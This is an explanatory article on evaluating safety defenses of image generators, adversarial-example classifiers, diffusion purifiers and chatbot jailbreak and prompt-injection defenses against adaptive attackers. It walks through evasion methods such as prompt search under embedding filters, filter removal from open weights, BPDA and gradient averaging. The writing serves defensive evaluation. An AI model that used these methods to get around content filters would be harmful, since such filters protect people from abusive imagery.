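# How safety defenses for image generators fare against attackers who know about them

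## Image generators, their safety defenses, and attackers who know about them

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most research on attacking and protecting these models concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. Researchers usually test on Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports that Stable Diffusion had produced more than 12 billion images by 2024, about 80 percent of the AI images on the internet.

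An image generator that can draw ordinary scenes can usually also draw gore, a sexual image of a real person, or a passable forgery in a living painter's style, so developers add safeguards. Many of these are inference-time defenses, which act only while somebody is using the model and leave its weights unchanged. How well such a defense works depends heavily on who is attacking. Somebody who has read a filter's code and has a couple of days to work on it is harder to stop than somebody who types a forbidden word into a website.

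### From prompt to picture

Generation starts with the text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into an embedding. The embedding is a table of numbers, with one row for each word or word fragment, that represents the text for the rest of the system. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had earlier trained to match pictures with captions.

The program then draws an array of random noise that is smaller than a picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues observed that diffusion on raw pixels uses much of its computation on detail nobody can see. So they trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that expands a latent back into a picture. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512 picture becomes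 a 64-by-64 latent. The program does all the denoising on the latent and runs the decoder once, at the end.

The denoising network does the main work, and the way it learns explains what it does. Take a training image, compress it to its latent $z_0$, and pick a step $t$ between 1 and $T$. Then spoil the latent with noise, by the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

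$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of Gaussian random numbers, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and with their settings $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ comes to about 0.006, so by the last step practically nothing of the image is left. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the spoiled latent, the step number and the embedding $c$ of the image's caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this loss small:

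$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences between the true and estimated noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over captioned images, noise draws and steps.

It may seem odd that a network which only ever estimates noise can draw. But anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, and rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the clean latent:

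$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,z_t \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The error in $\hat z_0$ is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, so estimating the noise more accurately also makes the estimate of the picture more accurate. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) works out this equivalence.

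To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise $z_T$ and repeats one update until it reaches $z_0$:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\tilde\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t\, n$$

In this update, $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise estimate in use, and $n$ is a little fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$, which the final step omits. The loop runs about 25 to 1,000 times, depending on the sampler. The decoder then turns $z_0$ into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, which will matter for counting successful attacks.

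The estimate $\tilde\epsilon$ is usually not the network's plain output. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. During training they replaced the conditioning information, at random, with an empty placeholder $\varnothing$, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the program combines the two estimates:

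$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

(Ho and Salimans wrote it as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the condition minus $w$ times the estimate without it, which is the same thing with $s = 1+w$.) The number $s$ is the guidance scale. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect at $s=0$, that $s=1$ gives the network's ordinary prompted estimate, and that values above 1 move the result past the prompted estimate, further from the unprompted one. Suppose one entry of the noise estimate is 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At $s=3$ the program uses 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9. Raising the guidance scale makes pictures match the prompt better but also resemble one another more.

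The bracketed term in that formula is a direction, roughly toward what the prompt describes. A program can also compute the direction toward something unwanted and subtract it.

### Where the defenses sit

That subtraction, called safety guidance, works inside the denoising loop. It pushes each noise estimate away from a chosen concept, such as nudity or gore, so that the user still gets a picture, ideally without that concept. A prompt filter acts earlier, before the text encoder has any effect on the image. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) groups together filters that detect, reject or rewrite an unsafe prompt. An output filter acts last and withholds the finished picture if a classifier scores it as forbidden. Stable Diffusion's safety checker is one example.

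Unlike these three defenses, concept erasure changes the model's weights. It edits a trained model, by further training or by direct calculation, so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object or kind of content. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), which attacks these methods, says they were developed partly because safety guidance is easy to evade for anyone with enough access to the model, whereas an edit to the weights leaves no separate component to switch off.

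Surveys classify these defenses differently. Zhang and colleagues divide them into external safeguards, which check or correct the prompt before it reaches the model, and internal safeguards, which modify the model's parameters or features. This puts safety guidance and concept erasure in the same category, which is reasonable for someone asking where in the software a defense operates. It is less useful for someone who has a copy of the model, because they can remove safety guidance by deleting the few lines of code that apply it, whereas a model with a concept erased stays edited, however well the edit worked.

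### What to assume about the attacker

A defense needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and of what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, arguing that a claim of safety without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The assumption that attackers know how a defense works is an old one in cryptography. In his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs set six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The key could stay hidden, but the tables, codebooks and devices could not, because too many people had to carry them and any engagement might expose them. The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same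 idea as "the enemy knows the system". In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone, with everything else counted as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*).

Kerckhoffs also disagreed with officers who thought a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because they believed orders in the field mattered for only that long. He replied that many messages matter for longer, and that once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every later one in the same key. Similarly, a prompt that gets past an image filter may take one person an evening to find, but others can then copy it from a forum in seconds.

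Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows completely how the defense works. They allow small secrets if the defender can replace them easily and the attacker cannot extract them by querying. A defense can use fresh randomness each time, for example, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution. A fixed random offset added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can find it by comparing expected with observed outputs. The threshold of an image filter seems to fail for a similar reason, since an attacker can locate it by patiently querying on either side. A company can still keep its filter private, and this may well delay attackers, but under the principle the delay doesn't count as robustness. Secrecy is hardly an option for a downloadable model, because the filter's code comes with the download.

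Access is a separate matter from knowledge, and here three levels need separate names.

With *query access*, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as on a commercial website. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that return numerical scores along with an answer from systems that return only the answer. Scores make the attacker's search much easier because they show which of two failed attempts came closer. Diffusion models add an in-between case, which *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls gray-box, where the attacker can extract the network's intermediate output at each step but has no access to the weights.

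An attacker with *white-box access* can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely, but does not change the model. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker with this access who also has the model's components, knows the erasure method, and has some example images of the erased concept and moderately significant computing power. They rule out modifying the weights because fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, would trivially bring the concept back if the attacker had enough example images. This restriction ensures that any concept that reappears was already in the erased model, but it isn't a realistic limit on someone who has downloaded a copy.

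An attacker with *tampering access* holds a copy of the model and can change its code, components or weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) uses the term for attacks that change a language model's internal activations or weights rather than its input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing them less precisely), distillation (training a second model on the outputs of another), merging and the insertion of backdoors. Removing a filter requires none of these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls input and output filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. The same paper reports, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others,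 that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A defense that withstands attackers with a given level of access also withstands those with less, but not necessarily those with more. For example, a defense that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands those who can only query it, but it may offer no protection against someone who can delete it.

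Researchers seem to disagree about the search budget, meaning the queries, optimization steps or training steps an attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues allow their attackers ample computing power and do not credit a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defender of released weights can do is make tampering onerous. Both positions are defensible where they apply, and a result that omits the budget is hard to use under either.

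### Static tests, adaptive tests and the success rate

A static attack is a fixed set of inputs made without regard to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or re-optimized with knowledge of that defense. Reusing an attack that defeated an earlier defense does not qualify as adaptive, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers commonly did this and called the result adaptive. Nasr and colleagues make a similar complaint about chatbot research, where papers test new defenses on published collections of prompts that worked against an earlier model.

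Static tests are still useful because failing one rules out a defense, but passing one shows very little. A defense is robust only if no attack within its threat model works, so a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. They also require attackers to stay within the threat model the defense states. Removing a filter from a private copy of a model does not refute a claim about a hosted service, though the demonstration may matter a great deal for deciding whether to release the weights.

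Developers can run adaptive tests on their own defenses. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts selected attention heads, small parts of the denoising network, during image generation. Its developers tested it against a white-box attacker with full knowledge of this mechanism. The attacker used a stand-in for the denoising process to optimize prompts that reduce the defense's activation, and the defended model then generated images from those prompts. Lower activation did not lead to unsafe images. This is much better evidence than a test on a list of old prompts, but it still comes from the people who built the defense, and the strength of the prompts depended on how closely the stand-in matched the real denoising process. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defense, or something close to it, wherever possible.

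The usual score for all such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the forbidden output as judged by a stated detector. For $N$ attempts with resulting pictures $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i)$$

where $J(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector finds the forbidden content and 0 otherwise. If a filter withholds the picture, $J$ is 0.

An attack's success rate is easy to calculate but hard to measure reliably. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues, mainly from chatbot tests, that two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and both measure it properly. One source of error is the detector used to judge the pictures. If it catches 80 percent of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, a true success rate of 50 percent will be measured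 as 41 percent. The error is worse if evaluators judge the pictures with the same classifier that serves as the output filter. That classifier has already cleared every picture that gets through, so the measured rate is zero no matter what the pictures show.

An attack's success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. If a prompt produces forbidden content in 5 percent of images, its one-shot success rate is 5 percent. An attacker who uses the same prompt to generate 50 images from independent starting noise and keeps the best one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, about 92 percent.

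Two honest tests of the same defense can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A hosted image generator must not draw dragons. Its prompt filter compares the embedding of each prompt with the embedding of the word "dragon" and refuses any prompt with a similarity above 0.6. The developers test it on 100 dragon prompts shared by users of an older, unfiltered generator. Those users had no reason to disguise their requests, and 98 of the prompts score above 0.6. Two get through, one of them produces a dragon, and the developers report an attack success rate of 1 percent.

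An attacker who knows about the filter takes the same 100 scenes and searches for wording that maximizes the chance of a dragon in the picture while keeping the similarity below 0.6. With query access and up to 200 queries per scene, the search succeeds against the unchanged filter for 83 of the 100 scenes.

The attacker had 200 tries per scene and the old prompts had one, but giving the old prompts more tries would not have raised the static rate above 2 percent. The filter checks only the text, so it would refuse the same 98 prompts whatever the starting noise. The gap comes from the attacker tailoring prompts to the filter. If the company later releases the generator for download, a user can skip the filter and paste in the old list, and perhaps 95 of the 100 prompts will then produce a dragon without any search.

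## Defenses against adversarial examples, 2017 to 2020

Most of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from work on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "frog" or "truck". Output filters on image generators are also classifiers, so these results are directly relevant to them. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers retested 32 published defenses for classifiers and got past 30 of them, at least in part. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, worked on all three studies.

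### Adversarial examples and how to find one

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier labels it wrongly. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$, it is a picture $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The double bars stand for a distance, and $\epsilon$ (a number here, unlike the noise in the diffusion formulas) is the largest distance the threat model allows. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single color value. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. Researchers most often test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs of ten kinds of object, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. This lets each color value change by up to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

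Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss. An attacker with white-box access changes the picture instead, to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\left(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L(x_i,y)$ is the loss on the current picture, and the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each color value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. $B$ is the set of pictures within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ pulls back any value that has strayed outside it. (Strictly speaking this is gradient ascent, but the name has stuck.)

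The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95 percent of clean pictures correctly, and PGD at 8/255 reduces its accuracy to almost zero.

### Ten detectors and an extra term in the loss

By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to label adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who did not know the detector existed, those who knew its design but not its weights, and those with full white-box access.

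Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their developers had believed, even against attackers who knew nothing about them. The developers had often tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 percent of the adversarial examples made by two simple older methods. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of ordinary pictures.

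White-box attackers got past all ten, mostly by adding the detector to the attack's loss. Without a detector, the attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. With one, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\left[\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\right]$$

The term $\ell$ falls as the wrong label becomes more likely, and $\ell_D$ stays positive until the detector no longer rates the picture as suspicious. The constant $c$ sets the weight of these two terms relative to keeping the change small. One detector, for example, flagged pictures whose internal features were unlike those of the training pictures. Against this detector, Carlini and Wagner set $\ell_D$ to reach zero only when the altered picture looked more typical than half of the training set.

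In most cases, attackers could add the extra term without changing images much more. Two detectors that relied on neural networks had caught about 98 percent of adversarial handwritten digits in the static test. Once the attack took them into account, it succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change grew only from 2.05 to about 2.3. The typicality detector raised the average change to 3.81, where people begin to notice it, but only for digits. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of adversarial examples already looked more typical than the originals. Another detector depended on the border pixels of the digit images, which are almost always black. Existing attacks happened to change those pixels, but an attacker could easily avoid doing so.

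The detector that held up best switched off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and flagged a picture if the answers varied too much from run to run. It still caught 60 percent of the examples Carlini and Wagner made with their first combined loss. They found that the detector's score was on a scale the search could not balance against the other terms in the loss. So they stopped optimizing that score and searched for pictures that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, which succeeded 98 percent of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times larger, though still invisible, and they considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have accurately reported a 60 percent detection rate against an adaptive attack.

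### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD works only if the gradient points toward a higher loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they deprived the attacker of a usable gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers bypassed six of the seven completely and one partly.

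A gradient can become useless in several ways. Rounding or compressing the picture makes the gradient zero or undefined. A randomized defense gives a different gradient on every run. If a defense passes the picture through a network repeatedly, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control during backpropagation.

For steps without a useful gradient, the researchers introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defense processes the picture with a function $g$ and classifies the result with $f$. The attacker runs both exactly as the defender would, but when computing the gradient replaces $g$ with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defenses only clean the picture up, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing:

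$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In an invented example, a defense rounds each pixel of a two-pixel picture to the nearest tenth, so (0.62, 0.34) becomes (0.6, 0.3). The classifier computes $2u_1 - 3u_2 + 0.1$ from the rounded pixels $u_1$ and $u_2$ and answers "cat" if the score is above zero. This picture scores 0.4, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel's value by up to 0.08.

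Plain PGD fails because moving the first pixel from 0.62 to 0.621 still gives 0.6 after rounding, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. A tester who tried only plain PGD would report perfect robustness. With BPDA, the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the rounded pixels, (2, −3), and acts as if the rounding were not there. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first pixel and increases the second. A step of 0.04 gives (0.58, 0.38), which rounds to (0.6, 0.4) and scores 0.1, still "cat". A second step gives (0.54, 0.42), which puts both pixels exactly at their limit. These values round to (0.5, 0.4) and score −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

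Against a random defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Each $r_i$ is a fresh draw of the defense's randomness. Suppose five typical draws give one pixel the gradients +4, −2, −1, +1 and −7. An attacker who used a single draw would move that pixel the wrong way two times in five. The average of the five draws, −1, has the right sign. One of the nine defenses resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers had called an attack over many random choices computationally "impossible". Averaging reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

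Testers can often spot obfuscated gradients from the results alone. An attack that takes one large step may succeed more often than one that takes many small steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Accuracy may also stay above zero when the attacker is allowed unlimited changes, which means the attack is failing. Another sign is that a white-box attack does worse than adversarial examples made for a different model, even though the white-box attacker knows more. This happened with thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, which replaces each color value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it kept 80 percent accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67 percent on adversarial examples made for a different model.

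### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Most researchers seem to have learned quickly to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. Most of the thirteen papers included an adaptive test, though at least three did not. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

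The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, for defenses from the 2018 and 2020 studies, first under attacks like those the developers had used and then under the stronger attacks.

| Retested | Defense | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| 2018 | The same, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| 2018 | PixelDefend, which moves pictures toward more probable ones | 46 | 9 |
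| 2020 | k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50 | 0.16 |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes across several networks | 57 | under 5 |
| 2020 | Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures | about 57 | 43.9 |
| 2020 | ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, with adversarial training | 50 | 32 |
| 2020 | One adversarially trained detector per class | 55 | 37 |

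The drops vary widely, and a nonzero figure in the last column is not always due to the defense. The classifier underneath mixup inference had 42.5 percent robust accuracy on its own, so the defense added almost nothing. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) reached about 50 percent by itself in the 2018 study, so adding thermometer encoding made it worse. The developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

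Some of the failures were mundane. In one case, using more and larger steps in the attack cut accuracy from 48 percent to 10 percent, and repeating the search and adding a different attack cut it to zero. ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step. Averaging cut the accuracy of the ME-Net version without adversarial training from 35 percent to 15 percent.

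One detector added noise to a picture and compared the classifier's outputs before and after. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of adversarial examples. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, or pictures so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered pictures whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. When they included noise in the search, the detector caught none of the altered pictures, though it still flagged some ordinary ones by mistake.

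The hardest case was the defense with one detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and at first expected it to resist attack. But the developers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the score of whichever wrong class was already highest, and that score could keep rising without ever passing the right class's score. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and compared its score with those of the other classes, which was enough to reduce accuracy from 55 percent to 37 percent.

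Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to work out what each defense depends on. AutoAttack, a popular set of ready-made attacks, had already been tried on four of the same defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr's team broke completely.

### Attacking through a diffusion purifier

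A later inference-time defense for classifiers uses a diffusion model, the same kind of model used in image generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming picture and removes it with the diffusion model before passing the result to the classifier. The noise masks the attacker's small changes, and denoising rebuilds a natural picture. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures get closer as noise increases. But too much noise also destroys the picture's content, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount.

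DiffPure does not require retraining the classifier. In its first results, it had 70.64 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 65.24 percent for the best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples without extra data.

Nie and colleagues tested their purifier against adaptive attacks. Computing a gradient through the whole purifier means working back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes too much memory to be practical. They used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward and uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are. They then ran AutoAttack with these gradients, averaged over the purifier's randomness.

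The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that their accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver. They built a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients directly through it. With these gradients, PGD with averaging reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack to 46.84 percent, compared with 74.38 percent with adjoint gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar purifier that its developers had tested with BPDA, fell from 75.59 percent to 24.06 percent.

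BPDA, which was very effective in 2018, made these purifiers look stronger than they were. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was still 81.45 percent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) convincingly attributes this to BPDA's approximation, which treats a defense as if it left the picture unchanged. That is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier redraws parts of even clean pictures, so the approximation is poor.

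*ADBM* (2024) reports a later test of DiffPure with full gradients and heavy averaging, which left accuracy at 45.83 or 41.21 percent, depending on how the purifier takes its steps. This is close to Lee and Kim's figure, so the true value is probably no higher than the low forties. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that the protection comes mainly from randomness, and that purifiers do poorly at removing the altered signal when the attacker also knows the random draws. Nie and colleagues' own tests support this, since a version of DiffPure with much less randomness kept only 39.86 percent accuracy against the original attack. An attacker can reduce the effect of this randomness by averaging over more draws.

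Testing a defense against an attacker who knows about it takes computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a classifier protected by a diffusion purifier. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19.9 percent. An attempt that used less computing time had not produced usable gradients and had left accuracy at 69 percent. A tester with less computing time available might well have published the 69 percent figure.

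An attacker who ignores the per-pixel limit can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) reports tests with DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025) that makes broad, smooth changes while keeping the picture similar overall. Denoisers have trouble removing such changes, and a variant of DiffPure fell to 0.0 percent on CIFAR-10. A new purifier held up substantially better in tests by its own developers. The original claim was about small per-pixel changes, so these results don't refute it, but someone trying to get a picture past a real filter has no reason to stay within that limit.

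### Sabre and the bugs that looked like robustness

Sabre is a filter that cleans a picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it, and was accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Its developers reported that, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, it cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29 percent to 11 percent. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of their code and reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero.

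The fault was a misuse of BPDA. The filter was already differentiable, but the developers' code replaced its gradient with the do-nothing approximation, which was much less useful to an attacker. The developers acknowledged the break and added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned, with a hand-made formula meant to give it a gradient. This gradient was not zero, as in the two-pixel example above, but negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved steadily away from the adversarial examples. Carlini used BPDA for the rounding step, where it was needed, and the attack again succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. A third version of the code rounded without any gradient, and its accuracy also fell to zero. In the fourth, PGD raised accuracy to 100 percent, and reversing its steps cut accuracy to 4 percent.

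Careful readers could have suspected a problem from the paper's results, without seeing the code. On a collection of speech recordings, the paper reported an accuracy of 83.57 percent without an attack and 95.68 percent under one. The developers replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise, and that clean recordings contain noise too, which might explain part of the difference. The paper also reported about 93 percent accuracy on pictures when an attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. Filtering cannot explain this result, because such an attacker can turn any picture plain gray. The developers accepted this in theory but answered that no attack method was guaranteed to find such a picture. They had also taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

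### What held up better, and what it costs

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study did not obfuscate gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The standard version chooses the network's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit, in practice using PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed picture correctly. This version kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the 2018 retest, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports no attack that invalidated its developers' claims. It probably lasted because it doesn't interfere with the gradient. It only trains the network on the attacks that testers later use against it.

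The formula also shows why adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. Every training step contains an attack, so if the attack takes ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The network also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. In comparisons published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without extra data classified 85 to 89 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 95 percent for an undefended classifier. Robust accuracy had reached about 65 percent on a mid-sized network and 68.56 percent with a larger network and extra data. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, it was below 40 percent even with the limit halved to 4/255.

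The protection is also narrow. One classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 49.0 percent accuracy against them, but only 19.2 percent against $\ell_2$ changes and 4.8 percent against an attack that slightly bends the picture. This is a serious drawback for protecting an image generator, because people who attack one through its prompts do not make small changes to a given picture, and there is no obvious $\epsilon$ to train against.

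Certified smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. It comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the result, so better attacks cannot invalidate the guarantee. However, the method requires running the classifier many times for each input, and the guarantee usually covers only small changes.

Progress on the standard benchmark has been slow. In 2024, Sabre's developers took 29 percent attack success as the state of the art, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71 percent on tiny pictures with only ten possible labels. The strong attacks on diffusion purifiers reported in 2025 and 2026 reduced robust accuracy to between zero and about 20 percent, though under conditions that are not directly comparable.

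## Twelve chatbot defenses retested in 2025

Chatbot developers protect their models with filters and extra training, much as developers of image generators do. In October 2025 Nasr and thirteen colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a retest of twelve such defenses. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many classifier defenses between 2017 and 2020. The developers of most of the twelve defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team reached more than 90 percent against most of the twelve.

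### The defenses

The retest covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads for an innocent user. Injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by sending email. Ten of the twelve defenses are meant to stop prompt injection. People who attack image generators are more like jailbreakers, but both kinds of attacker can reword their text as often as they like.

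Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective string found by optimization.

StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers retrain the model, so strictly speaking they are not inference-time defenses. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a stray instruction to the beginning or end of a document and training the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the stray instruction.

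Four of the twelve defenses are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small text classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they closely resemble the prompt filters on image generators.

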